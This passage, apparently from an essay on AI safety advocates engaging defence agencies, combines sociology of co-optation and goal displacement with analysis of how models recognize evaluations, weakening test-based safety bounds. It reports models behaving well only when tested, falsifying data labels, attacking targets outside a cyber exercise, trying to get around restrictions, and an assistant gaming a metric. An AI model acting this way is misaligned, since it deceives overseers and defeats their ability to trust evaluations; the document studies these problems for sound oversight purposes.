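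Avoiding misalignment is a very intangible goal, because nobody can observe a model's goals directly and success means that something has not happened. A procurement office can't easily write a contract for a model that would never act against its operators, but it can write one for a test score. Apollo Research's proposal to set acceptable failure rates on tests for scheming would supply such a score and partly address the AI Now Institute's complaint that alignment lacks thresholds. But a threshold also gives the contractor a reason to train the model until it passes. The training may remove the deception, or it may only teach the model to behave during the test, much as the telephone company's assistant reduced repeat calls without solving problems.

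Specific, difficult targets often improve performance, which is why managers like them, but people tend to neglect whatever the target leaves out. People in an office whose test scores rise each year will therefore find it hard to believe that the office is drifting from its aim.

### How institutions absorb challengers

Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) is the classic study of co-optation. The US government created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to build dams, generate electricity and develop one of the country's poorest regions. Powerful local interests could have obstructed it, so its leaders promised to work through the region's existing institutions.

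Selznick defined co-optation as bringing new people into an organization's leadership or policy-making to avert a threat to its stability or existence. In formal co-optation, the organization offers people a public role and some responsibility but no power, usually because it needs legitimacy. In informal co-optation, it quietly gives influence to people strong enough to harm it.

Selznick's main example of informal co-optation was the TVA's farm programme. The agency ran the programme through the state agricultural colleges and their extension services, which had close ties to the American Farm Bureau Federation and to better-off farmers. The TVA gained local support, and its own agricultural staff began to defend the colleges' interests inside the agency. According to Selznick, the TVA then retreated from its policy of keeping a wide strip of land around its reservoirs in public ownership.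 It also sided with the colleges against other federal agencies that worked with poor farmers and on soil conservation.

So the absorbing institution may be the one that changes. Whether AI safety advocates could change the Pentagon this way depends partly on what they could withhold. Companies that supply advanced models can withhold them. A small research group has much less to bargain with, although its testing skills may be scarce. If Selznick is right, we should expect the companies to gain influence over policy and the researchers to get seats on advisory boards.

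Even the TVA case is open to dispute. *Power Plays*, a historical reanalysis of the agency's early years, emphasizes New Deal conflicts, the politics of policy networks and "ruthless domination". On that view, some of what looks like an exchange of support for influence may have been one faction's victory over another. Observers of AI policy could make a similar mistake by blaming a change of vocabulary for a defeat that a hostile official would have inflicted on the advocates anyway.

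An institution may also decide against co-optation. Holdo (2020), in *Power Games*, argues that elites choose between co-opting a movement and cooperating with it conditionally, depending on whether legitimacy seems useful for their goals. Holdo and Bengtsson, in *Non-Cooptation as Strategy*, point out that co-opted groups can no longer appear credible and independent, so they lose their legitimacy and become politically irrelevant. Their approval is then of little use to the institution. A defence agency that wants to convince Congress that its AI is under control therefore has a reason to let outside evaluators fail a model. If the agency only needs technical help, it has less reason to care whether the evaluators look independent.

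Coy and Hedeen's *A Stage Model of Social Movement Co-optation* (2005) examines a slower form of absorption in community mediation, in which volunteers help people settle disputes outside court. The American movement arose in the late 1970s among people who found the justice system costly, slow and unresponsive. Its advocates also valued social justice and wanted communities to control how they resolved conflicts. Over the next 25 years, mediation became more institutionalized, and its relationship with the courts led to various degrees of co-optation.

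The model has four stages. First, the movement and the authorities start dealing with each other. The authorities then take over some of the movement's language and techniques, the movement's programmes become more like those of the authorities, and regulation makes the new arrangement permanent. A neighbourhood mediation centre could go through all four stages without making an obviously bad decision. A judge might refer a few cases to it, and later the court might offer to pay for each case. The centre takes more cases and starts reporting settlement rates. Eventually the state introduces qualifications for mediators, which many of the original volunteers lack. An AI testing group might likewise go from a trial contract to an official test method, and finally to a certificate that only firms with security-cleared staff can issue.

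Coy and Hedeen built the model from this one movement, so the movement can't serve as an independent test of it. They suggest that scholars of other movements may find the model useful "in whole or in part".

### Organizations that kept or recovered their goals

In *The Volunteers* (1957), David Sills studied the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, which paid for the care of polio patients and for research, including the work on Jonas Salk's vaccine. The foundation was losing its purpose because researchers had announced in 1955, after a large trial the year before, that the vaccine worked. Sills argued that an organization in this position could adopt a new goal, a change sociologists call goal succession, and keep the commitment of its members. The foundation did so in 1958, when it took up birth defects.

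The case fits poorly with Michels's argument because the foundation, wishing to survive, put its experienced volunteers to work on another serious problem. It is less reassuring for AI safety organizations. A group that turns to preventing the theft of model weights may call this succession, but misalignment, its original problem, remains unsolved. The change would be legitimate if the group had concluded on the merits that theft was the greater danger, but it would be goal displacement if the group had changed focus because contracts were available for that work.

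In "Social Movement Organizations" (1966), Mayer Zald and Roberta Ash argued that a movement organization may grow more conservative, but it may also become more radical, split, merge with another or disappear. The outcome depends on conditions such as public sentiment and competition from similar organizations. They proposed, for instance, that an organization is better able to resist pressure to change its goals if it demands strong commitment from its members and tries to change individuals instead of society.

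AI safety groups that address the government are trying to change an institution, so by Zald and Ash's reasoning they are exposed to goal displacement. Recruiting people who care a lot about misalignment gives some protection, but a group could lose it by growing quickly and hiring engineers who see the work as an ordinary defence job. Zald and Ash illustrated these propositions with examples and left them for others to test.

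In "Breaking the Iron Law of Oligarchy" (2000), Kim Voss and Rachel Sherman compared local unions in Northern California and found some that had become conservative and then changed back. Many American unions had settled into handling the grievances and contracts of existing members, but some of these locals returned to recruiting new workers and to disruptive protest. In those that changed most, a political crisis had brought in new leaders, some leaders or staff had been activists outside the labour movement, and the national union had pushed for change. Michels would not have expected the push from the national union, because he thought leaders were the source of conservatism.

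For an AI safety organization, a donor or an independent board might fill the role of the national union, and a serious AI incident might be the crisis. Voss and Sherman compared unions that had changed to different degrees, which makes their explanation more credible than one based only on successes. But the unions they studied had elected leaders, and an advocacy group's staff usually cannot vote out the director.

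### Five predictions

None of these sociologists wrote about AI safety advocates. This section applies their work and frame alignment theory to advocates who address defence and intelligence agencies, so its predictions are inferences.

1. *The concern survives best where both frames already share the diagnosis.* This follows from the condition that Benford and Snow attached to bridging. If officials already accept that a system can cause harm without an enemy, advocates don't have to trade that idea away to get a hearing. The officials can also notice for themselves when a measure no longer deals with the problem. The concern should therefore do better with system-safety engineers than with counter-intelligence staff. It would count against the prediction if offices that used to trace every danger to an adversary later tested for deception by the model itself as often as system-safety offices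 did. To avoid circularity, a researcher would have to classify the offices from documents that predate their contact with the advocates.

2. *The host institution keeps the parts that need no new diagnosis, such as misuse, theft and tampering.* An agency already has people who know how to deal with thieves and saboteurs, and Merton gives reasons to think they will apply the skills they have. Suppose advocates submit a list of recommendations, some against theft and others against misalignment. If the agency adopted both kinds at about the same rate, the prediction would fail. The comparison should be between measures of similar cost and maturity, however. An agency might buy secure hardware and decline a test for hidden goals because the hardware is on the market and the test is still experimental.

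3. *Measurable proxies replace the intangible aim.* The use of a measure doesn't show this, because no agency can test a model without one. It becomes visible when the measure and the aim conflict. For instance, a model might pass a deception test while writing in its reasoning that it is probably being tested. If the office records a pass and approves the model, the score has replaced the aim. If offices regularly withheld approval in such cases, or redesigned the test, that would be evidence against the prediction.

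4. *Dependence on the host for money, access and careers speeds the change.* Access may create more dependence than money does, since an evaluator of classified systems cannot continue without a clearance and may be unable to complain in public about losing it. Personal contacts can help up to a point. *Solidarity No More*, which draws on elite interviews and media analysis from Poland after its transition to democracy, argues that activists with former comrades in the state could influence minor issues. On broader policy, the institutional pressures on those comrades caused splits, and the old ties became a liability. By analogy, a researcher with friends in the Pentagon might get a test protocol amended but fail to delay a deployment. The prediction would be wrong if groups that live on defence contracts changed their research no faster than groups that live on donations. It would also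 be in trouble if the change usually came before the money, because then the contracts might only be attracting groups that had already lost interest in misalignment.

5. *The new vocabulary causes disputes among advocates.* Nuclear disarmament groups quarrelled when they extended their frame, and institutions that let some activists in often divide the movement and radicalize part of it. AI safety advocates outside the agencies may accuse those inside of giving up on restraint, and the insiders may reply that nobody else is getting any tests done. Several years of wide use of the vocabulary without public criticism, resignations or splits over it would count against the prediction. Arguments about how fast to develop AI are not enough to confirm it, because advocates could have those without any contact with the military. The dispute would have to concern the vocabulary or the relationship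 with the agencies.

### Decoupling as a rival account

Much of this reasoning assumes that an organization's language and its work influence each other. John Meyer and Brian Rowan gave reasons to doubt this in "Institutionalized Organizations" (1977). They noted that society expects organizations to have certain departments, procedures and job titles, and that an organization gains legitimacy and resources by adopting them, whether or not they help it do its work. A bus company, for example, has to serve its required routes even if few people ride them. These expectations may get in the way of the work or contradict one another. When they do, the organization keeps up the official structure for outsiders while its staff do what the work requires, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Decoupling depends on trust in the staff and on avoiding close inspection.

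The alternative to goal displacement is that advocates adopt new terms and keep doing the same work. An AI safety lab might write "assurance" in its grant proposals where it used to write "misalignment", and run the same experiments. Scientists may have done something similar when funding for nanotechnology grew, by relabeling existing projects. If so, the original concern survives because the new terms were mainly for the funder.

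The host institution can also decouple, with a worse result. An agency could add "alignment" to its strategy but keep buying and fielding models as before, so the advocates would have changed its documents without changing what it does about misalignment.

A researcher has to examine the work itself to distinguish decoupling from displacement. One could collect a lab's experiments from the two years before and the two years after it took defence money, and remove the titles and introductions. Independent reviewers would judge whether each experiment could detect wrong goals that a model had acquired without any outsider's involvement. If the proportion of experiments that could do so stayed the same while the language changed, that would support decoupling, whereas a fall would support displacement. For an agency, the comparable evidence would be its contracts, test requirements and decisions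 about models that failed.

Decoupling is easier under a general research grant with an annual report than under a contract with monthly deliverables, because the grant leaves a lab much freer to choose its experiments. Even under a grant, decoupling may not last. The founders know what they meant by "assurance" in the proposal, but the people they hire to do assurance work may not, and after a few years those people will be choosing the experiments.

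## Whether assurance terms can express the misalignment concern

A lab that writes "assurance" in its grant proposals can keep working on misalignment only if the word is broad enough to include that work. Whether it is depends largely on what defence terms imply about why systems fail. These implications also matter for the prediction that the misalignment concern survives best where both sides already share the diagnosis, because people who use a term every day tend to accept the explanation of failure it implies.

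The misalignment diagnosis is that training alone can give a model the wrong goal and that such a model may behave well only while it is being tested. An assurance term may express only one of these two claims.

### What the terms imply about the cause of failure

An engineer measures the reliability of a ship's pump by counting how often it breaks down over many hours of use. Pumps break down without an enemy, because seals wear and bearings crack, so "reliability" easily conveys the first part of the diagnosis. But the engineer also assumes that the pump runs on the test bench much as it would at sea. That assumption is safe for a pump, and even for the Patriot's faulty timing software, which could not distinguish a test range from Dhahran, but it isn't safe for a model that can recognize a test. Apollo Research's definition of reliability solves this in principle by covering what a model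 is disposed to do, but a test engineer may still read the word in its ordinary sense.

Assurance is a broader term because it can cover any cause of failure. Defence organizations group test, evaluation, verification and validation under the name TEVV. According to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, verification checks that a system meets its safety specifications, and validation checks that it fulfils its purpose in its operational environment without unacceptable risk.

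These checks fit the two routes to misalignment fairly well. The telephone company's assistant, which reduced repeat calls by wearing customers down, would pass verification if the specification mentioned only repeat calls, but it should fail validation. The agent that learned to go to the coin's usual place would pass both if the testers never moved the coin. So testers can already describe a badly chosen goal in these terms, and catch a badly learned one by varying the conditions. Neither check, as usually described, covers whether the system could tell it was being tested, but the definition of assurance doesn't prevent a test office from adding that question.

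Tamper-resistance fits the misalignment concern worst because it implies an intruder, but it has one legitimate use here. Test results apply only to the model that the testers examined, and a tamper-resistant design gives a commander some reason to think that the model in the field is the same one. The term would express more of the concern if designers counted the model itself among the parties who might tamper, for instance with the records of its own tests, but an official who hears only "tamper-resistant" is unlikely to think of that.

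### What 3,000 clean trials establish

Suppose a contract allows a model to disobey its operators in at most one task in 1,000. Testers run 3,000 tasks and see no disobedience. If the true failure rate were 0.1% and the trials were independent, the chance of a clean record would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. A higher failure rate would make a clean record less likely, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. They can estimate this limit by dividing 3 by the number of failure-free trials.

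The calculation also requires the trials to represent real use. If the model recognizes 90% of the 3,000 trials as tests and behaves well in those regardless of what it would do in real use, only the other 300 provide evidence about real use. They support a bound of 3 divided by 300, or 1%. The testers still see 3,000 successes, so they may report a bound ten times tighter than their evidence supports. If the model recognizes every trial, the trials give no bound, because a model that would disobey in every real task would produce the same results as one that never would.

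| Trials the model recognizes | Trials that inform | Bound on the failure rate | Clean trials needed for a 0.1% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 50% | 1,500 | 0.2% | 6,000 |
| 90% | 300 | 1% | 30,000 |
| 99% | 30 | 9.5% | 300,000 |
| All | 0 | None | No number is enough |

Counting only the 300 unrecognized trials is a worst case. A model may recognize a test and still act exactly as it would have otherwise, in which case all 3,000 trials count, but testers usually can't tell whether it did. The 300 trials may also be routine tasks, such as formatting a supply list, which reveal little about what the model would do when it had more to gain.

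The trials may also not be independent. In October 2025, Anthropic decided not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of scenarios meant to tempt a model into blackmail, attempted murder or framing someone for a crime. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), the company explained that the model had often said it was in a test, and that the set consisted of many similar variants of three core scenarios. If a model's response to one variant settled its response to all the others, 3,000 such trials would provide only as much evidence as three, and the bound would be 63%. Real variants probably differ enough to provide more evidence than that, but they should not be treated as 3,000 separate pieces of evidence.

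### Evidence that models recognize tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. The team, which included two researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), collected 746 records of chats and computer tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They showed each record to a model and asked it up to five questions, such as whether the exchange probably came from a test suite or a production setting. The record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

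Li and colleagues then calculated how often a randomly chosen test would score higher than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families did best. A score of 0.89 doesn't mean a model recognizes 89% of tests, so the 90% in the calculation above is still only an illustration. The researchers also asked the models directly, and they treat the result as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted.

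Evaluators have also often found that models recognise tests without being prompted. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests by Apollo Research in which the model's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the three days it had for testing, the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator of another frontier model declined to issue any alignment assessment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

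One of Apollo's results shows how a large number of trials can mislead. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, but in none of 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm that false data would do. Dividing 3 by 20,000 gives an upper bound of 0.015% on the falsification rate with that prompt. A procurement office would find that reassuring, but all 20,000 runs came from the same simulated task, so the bound is almost no evidence of how Astra would behave in a different task.

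Counting how often models write that they are being tested can also understate how often they recognize tests. Anthropic acknowledges in its report on Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*, that the model can often distinguish tests from real use without mentioning the difference. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* similarly reports that, in six models, a simple classifier could use internal activity to separate test prompts from deployment prompts.

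None of this proves that recognizing a test changes what a model does. The best evidence that it can comes from experiments that Li and colleagues cite, in which researchers altered a model's internal representation of being tested and its safety-relevant behaviour shifted. There is therefore good evidence that models recognize many tests, and some evidence that they act on that recognition. The claim that a deployed model has hidden a harmful goal this way would need separate evidence.

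A model that recognizes a test may also behave worse, if it concludes that nothing in the test is real. AISI ran Astra through simulated cyber exercises and saw it attack targets outside the exercise. According to OpenAI's card, AISI could not yet tell how far the model's suspicion of a simulation had influenced this. Even if it had, the suspicion would be a poor excuse, because models from other companies had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated in earlier security incidents. A failed test is therefore also harder for a test office to interpret than it looks.

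Part of the problem is that models can sometimes tell they are being tested. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 guessed it was in a test of political flattery and asked the evaluators to be honest about it. The evaluators called the test "somewhat clumsy". OpenAI has tried a more realistic method, in which the new model redoes the last step of past coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. When another model had to pick the real version from each pair, it picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Astra's reasoning still showed awareness of evaluation in 9.6% of these tasks.

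A defence tester would recognize this method as a step towards operational testing, which is already part of the department's procedures. An office could replay old logistics requests in the same way. But it would learn little from ordinary requests about how a misaligned model would behave in a rare crisis, when the model had much more to gain from misbehaving, and the office has few past crises to replay.

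### The objection from safety engineering

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West worry more that defence will lose the meaning of its terms than that alignment researchers will lose their concern by adopting them. Selznick described something similar at the Tennessee Valley Authority, where the institution itself changed when it absorbed outsiders.

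Khlaaf and West start their argument from risk thresholds. A society's risk tolerance is the amount of risk it will accept for a given purpose, and a threshold is the level above which somebody has to act. Khlaaf and West take this account from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found risk analysis for nuclear power. Starr proposed an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, roughly the risk people accept in ordinary life. He thought engineers in a democracy should estimate the risks and let others decide how much to accept. Khlaaf and West accuse AI companies and AI safety organizations of making that decision themselves.

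Safety integrity levels (SILs) are an example of a usable threshold. Each level limits how often a protective function may fail when needed. An emergency valve at SIL 1 may fail in 1% to 10% of emergencies. Each further level divides the permitted failure rate by ten, so SIL 4 allows 0.001% to 0.01%.

These levels were made for protective functions, and applying them to a model's conduct is only an analogy, but it gives the testing calculation a practical meaning. The 3,000 clean trials support a rating at the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3. If the model recognized 90% of them as tests, they support only the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2. Reaching even the lower edge of SIL 4 would take 30,000 clean trials that the model did not recognize as tests.

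A traditional safety case argues that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a defined environment, using a threshold set beforehand. Khlaaf and West object that Google DeepMind's safety framework reverses this order by using a safety case to help set the target. They also object that companies promise to show that a model will not "autonomously" try to undermine safety measures or cause a "catastrophe", but neither define these words nor attach numbers to them. An official who sees the phrase "safety case" may think that the system has met a military standard when it has only met the developer's own.

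"Red-teaming" has changed meaning too. In security, a red team stages an attack on an organization to test whether its people detect it and respond. AI developers use the word for probing a model until it produces something harmful and then adjusting its safeguards. Khlaaf and West think the nearest equivalent in TEVV is stress-testing, in which testers feed a system unusual inputs to find where it fails. They add that red-teaming can't support a safety claim unless somebody has specified the setting in which the harm would occur. They think certifying a general-purpose model for every military use makes as little sense as certifying aircraft in general, since an aviation authority certifies a particular design.

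Much of this is persuasive. An official who accepts a redefined safety case has been misled even if everyone involved meant well, and requiring a specific use and a stated threshold would improve most briefings on misalignment. The charge that AI safety organizations invoke an arms race to speed up adoption fits advocates who promote their tests as a way to field AI ahead of China, but it is less fair as a general claim because many of these organizations ask for restraint.

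Khlaaf and West's definition of safety covers misalignment, although they criticize alignment research for studying a system's intent instead of its hazards and regard claims about models with harmful aims as speculative and impossible to verify. The definition requires protection from a system's harmful effects, "including due to the system intent itself", so it would apply to a model whose training gave it a dangerous goal. The dispute is therefore mainly about the evidence and the missing thresholds, and the evidence that models can recognize tests has grown since they wrote.

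That evidence is also a problem for their proposal that defence return to established testing. Such testing gives a valid failure rate only if behaviour in the tests represents behaviour in use. A traditional tester who ran 3,000 trials on a recent model without checking whether it recognized that it was being tested would report a precise failure rate with little evidence that it applied in use.

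### What safety-case research has answered

Khlaaf and West acknowledge one attempt to repair the safety case for AI, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) by Ibrahim Habli and colleagues. They credit it with trying to make general safety arguments easier to verify, but object that it still contains no concrete thresholds and leaves the decision about acceptable risk to "AI advisors". The paper therefore partly addresses the objection about loose argument, but not the one about who decides.

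Li and colleagues write that any safety case built on a test the model can easily recognize has to allow for the possibility that the model would behave differently in use. They want developers to publish recognition scores beside test results. Safety engineers already have a way to handle such doubts about evidence. They record a "defeater", a reason why a claim in the safety case might be false, and must then address it in the case. Khlaaf and West themselves cite defeaters as the established remedy for one-sided safety cases.

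Suppose a safety case for a model that plans supply convoys claims that the model always stops when an officer cancels a plan, and cites 3,000 clean trials. A reviewer adds the defeater "the model may have recognized the trials". The team now has to show that the model didn't recognize them, replay real cancellations that the model can't easily distinguish from live ones, or reduce the claim to what the remaining trials support. If the team can do none of these, the case fails and the model stays out of service. The safety case thus expresses both parts of the diagnosis, and much of the restraint, in safety engineers' terms.

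Defence tends to keep safety cases and security cases separate, so both sets of reviewers could miss a deceptive model. The safety reviewers could assume that the security case covers it, while the security reviewers look for foreign agents.

Thresholds remain the weakest part of the reply. Apollo proposes writing acceptable failure rates for scheming tests into defence contracts. That would set a threshold, and a contracting officer is at least more accountable to the public than a company's policy team. But the threshold would depend on the same tests that models can recognize as tests.

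Developers often use words instead. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 rates the model's overall alignment risk as "very low". Khlaaf and West could reasonably ask how low that is, and for which use. *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s System Card*, a critique of an earlier Anthropic report, found some of the report's verdicts more confident than its methods warranted, though it did not claim that the model was unsafe.

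The same Anthropic card does give a rate from actual use. In the company's internal deployment, monitoring caught attempts to get around restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of completions. Such figures are less artificial than test results, but this one includes only what the monitoring caught. On a network that handled a million completions a day, a rate just under 0.01% would also mean almost 100 attempts daily, and an official would have to know how much damage each could do before calling the risk very low.

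### Quality as safety

In The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, a former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the US government, argues that high quality is the only true form of safety in national security. On this view, testers should score a model statistically against the conditions of a particular mission and accredit it for that use alone. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems already sets this standard by requiring realistic operational testing and appropriate human judgment over the use of force. Many defence officials may find this view more natural than either alignment or formal safety cases.

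This view does not depend on there being an enemy, and like Khlaaf and West, it insists on a specific use. Advocates can also use the official's own standard of realism to argue that a test is bad if the model can recognize it. But the claim that the highest-performing AI is the safest overlooks the Center for a New American Security's example of a targeting system that only gets better at finding the wrong targets.

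The essay's opening example supports the same conclusion. In the film *The Hunt for Red October*, a Soviet captain switches off his torpedoes' safety features, and one homes in on his own submarine. The torpedo did exactly what its makers had programmed it to do, as the former official observes, so a better torpedo of the same design would have hit the submarine sooner.

The former official ends the essay by writing that we should never give a future "Super-Human" computer the keys to the missile silos, however smart it is. If safety depended only on quality, a good enough computer could eventually be trusted with them. At least on nuclear weapons, then, the former official accepts a limit that applies regardless of test scores.

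## Case studies of advocates who addressed security institutions

Long before AI researchers did, opponents of nuclear weapons had to choose whether to describe the problem in their own terms or the military's. Campaigners on climate change and AIDS later faced the same choice. These cases can show how advocates keep or lose their original concern, and whether the five predictions describe anything real people have experienced. They can't show how often each outcome occurs, because scholars picked them for being interesting and nobody has drawn a representative sample of such campaigns.

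### A year among nuclear strategists

In 1984 Carol Cohn, a college teacher who thought American nuclear policy badly misguided, attended a two-week summer workshop on nuclear strategy. She then stayed for a year at the host university's centre for defence technology and arms control. She reports what she learned in *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (Cohn, 1987). Her method was participant observation, in which the researcher joins the group under study. She attended lectures, talked with civilian strategists and interviewed graduate students at the beginning, middle and end of their training.

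The strategists called an attack on cities a "countervalue attack" and the people it killed "collateral damage". Cohn had expected euphemisms, but she was surprised to like the men who used them. She found many of them funny, intelligent and decent, so she looked for an explanation in their language instead of their characters.

At first she vowed to ask her questions in ordinary English. However well informed the questions were, the men treated her as ignorant or simple-minded. When she switched to phrases such as "escalation dominance", they drew her into long discussions that taught her a great deal. But she found she could no longer express her own ideas. The vocabulary had no word for peace, and the nearest term was "strategic stability", which meant a balance between numbers and types of weapons. Anyone who said "peace" sounded like an activist.

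One of the strategists' calculations counts only surviving weapons, so the number of deaths doesn't affect the result. It assumes that destroying a missile in its silo takes about two warheads. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles with one warhead each. An attacker who fired all 1,000 would destroy only 500 and have none left, while the victim would still have 500. If each missile carried ten warheads, 200 missiles could destroy all 1,000 on the other side. The calculation usefully shows that missiles with one warhead give both sides less reason to strike first. But Cohn quotes a commentator who concluded from this reasoning that the aggressor "ends up worse off than the aggressed", even though perhaps a thousand nuclear bombs would just have exploded in the victim's country.

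Cohn found that people who argued within nuclear strategy ended up debating good and bad nuclear weapons and stopped asking whether to have them at all. AI safety advocates who argue within the terms of security institutions could likewise stop arguing for restraint. For example, an official can use failure rates to choose between two AI models, but the rates don't show whether either model should be used for the job.

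The language also affected what Cohn thought about. Within a few weeks she had stopped noticing it. She could spend a day or two absorbed in a new military argument for "no first use", a promise not to be the first to use nuclear weapons in a conventional war, before realizing with horror that she had forgotten the moral argument. She concluded that learning the language is "a transformative, rather than an additive, process".

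If she is right, decoupling is harder than it looks, because an AI lab that adopts "assurance" only for its funders is assuming that the term adds to its researchers' vocabulary without changing how they think. Her experience also qualifies the prediction that dependence speeds the change, since daily conversation with the strategists was enough to alter her thinking, though nothing in her account suggests that she wanted a career among them.

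This is one person's account of one centre, which she does not name, so others who were there can't easily dispute it. She was, however, hard to influence, because she arrived opposed to the strategists' work and on her guard. She also recovered enough to write the essay. IGCC (2025), a University of California institute that hosted the 1987 conference where a version of the essay appeared, has since revisited it as an idea that may help explain the present.

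The strategists planned for whatever Soviet forces could do, because nobody could be certain what Soviet leaders intended. Cohn objected that planners then start to believe the other side intends whatever it is capable of. Planning around capabilities might still help AI safety advocates, because a model's goals are even harder to observe than a government's, and an official can limit what a model could do with its access without first deciding whether it is misaligned.

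Cohn also doubted that speaking the language brings much influence. She suspected that strategic reasoning mostly hid the actual grounds for governments' decisions, though she did not study how governments made them. Such concealment would be decoupling by the host institution. If defence agencies treat AI the same way, even an excellent assurance argument will change few decisions about deployment.

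### Scientists who influenced Soviet arms control

In *Unarmed forces*, Evangelista (1999) used Russian archives and interviews with Russian and Western activists and policymakers to trace Soviet policy on nuclear testing, conventional forces and missile defence. Much of the book concerns scientists who worked across the Cold War divide, notably at the Pugwash conferences, where Soviet and Western scientists had met since 1957. Evangelista finds that these scientists at times played a crucial role in Soviet decisions by supplying information and ideas to a closed society and encouraging moderate responses over hard-line ones.

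Missile defence is a good example of why fluency mattered. In the 1960s American scientists explained to Soviet colleagues why a shield against missiles could be dangerous, even though it sounds harmless. If one side can stop most of the other's missiles, the other side will build more to get through. In a crisis, the other side may also fear that an attack would destroy most of its missiles and that the shield would stop the rest. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still defended such systems when he met President Johnson in 1967. Five years later the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which strictly limited missile defences.

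This argument relies on the same counting of surviving weapons that Cohn found so narrow, and it helped produce a treaty that limited weapons but did not bring disarmament. Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein's 1955 manifesto, which led to the Pugwash conferences, had urged governments to settle all their disputes peacefully. The treaty did much less than that, but both governments accepted an important part of the scientists' warning, that they could drift towards a catastrophe neither wanted. Defence officials have therefore accepted a danger that does not depend on an enemy's intentions at least once before, although in that case there was still an enemy.

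According to *Physics Today*'s review of *Unarmed Forces*, the establishments of both countries tended to dismiss the scientists as "amateurs". The scientists also got only part of what they asked for. In 1962, scientists at Pugwash proposed sealed automatic stations that would detect underground nuclear tests and reduce the need for foreign inspectors. The governments still could not agree on inspections, so the treaty they signed in 1963 did not cover underground tests.

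Evangelista links the scientists' influence to the structure of the state. In a highly centralized government, outsiders have few ways to reach decision-makers, but persuading one leader can change policy. When Soviet politics opened up in the late 1980s, both supporters and opponents of arms control could reach more officials. The American system that AI safety advocates face is more like this later Soviet one. They can approach Congress, several agencies and many programme offices, but persuading one office may not commit anyone else.

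The book follows the same issues under successive Soviet leaders and includes periods when the scientists achieved little, so it largely avoids the circularity that Benford complained about. It is still hard to establish why a leader changed his mind. According to notes of a 1994 interview, Evangelista said that the Soviet archives held less than one might hope (*Matthew Evangelista, 1994*, Russian Peace and Democracy). He later wrote in an ISSF forum that newer research on the Soviet scientists gives a much richer account than he had been able to give.

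According to the interview notes, the Soviet adviser Georgy Arbatov and the foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze both pointed to the importance of Olof Palme, the Swedish prime minister who had promoted "common security", the view that neither side could make itself safe at the other's expense. This borrowed idea went further than arms control, and for a military that had planned to win, it was closer to frame transformation than to frame bridging.

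### Peace groups that addressed the public

Most peace activists had no such access to leaders and spoke to the public instead, but they still had to decide how respectable to sound. Benford's *Frame Disputes within the Nuclear Disarmament Movement* (1993) examined the resulting quarrels among groups in Austin, Texas. The groups agreed that nuclear war was a serious danger but disagreed on the diagnosis. Some wanted to campaign on the underlying causes of the arms race, and others on the weapons alone. They also had what Benford called frame resonance disputes, which Benford and Snow describe as disagreements over how to present reality to mobilize the most people.

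The movement's use of former defence officials, such as Admiral Carroll, shows how the choice of spokesperson can affect what a movement identifies as the problem. An admiral's authority comes from a career in the armed forces, so he is convincing when he argues that a particular missile is a mistake, but he is an awkward spokesman for a group that blames the armed forces themselves for the danger. Similarly, a former intelligence officer who speaks for AI safety may be most convincing when arguing that current tests are poor, and the organizers may choose that claim partly to suit the speaker.

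The Austin case only weakly supports the prediction that a borrowed vocabulary causes disputes, because groups that disagreed about the causes of the arms race would probably have quarrelled whatever words they used. Hardnack (2019), in *Gramsci and Goffman, together at last*, reads Benford as treating the disputes as undermining movements, although Benford and Snow's review described them as harmful to some groups and helpful to others. Hardnack sees them instead as attempts by one part of a movement to win the leadership of the rest, so the intended audience is often the movement's own allies. An AI safety group that announces that the Pentagon listens to it may likewise be addressing donors and rival groups as much as the Pentagon.

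After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American peace groups' calls for restraint could easily sound unpatriotic. *Harnessing and Challenging Hegemony* (Maney, Woehrle and Coy, 2005) examines how these groups responded. Hegemony here means roughly the persuasive power of the ideas that support those in charge. According to *A Typology of Oppositional Knowledge* (Coy, Woehrle and Maney, 2008), a group harnesses an accepted symbol by giving it a different meaning, and challenges the symbol by rejecting it entirely. The slogan "peace is patriotic" harnesses patriotism to oppose a war. A group could harness the term "national security" by arguing that bombing would make Americans less safe, or challenge it by denying that security has much to do with armed force.

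A peace group's approach depended partly on whom it wanted to reach. *Framing Policy after 9/11* (2005), a conference paper, compared President Bush's speeches with statements that nine peace groups issued before the end of 2001. The groups used dominant ideas to win over people beyond their usual supporters, and challenged those ideas to keep the supporters they had. The groups, which could not rely on the authority of elected office, gave a larger share of their text to evidence and moral argument than the president did.

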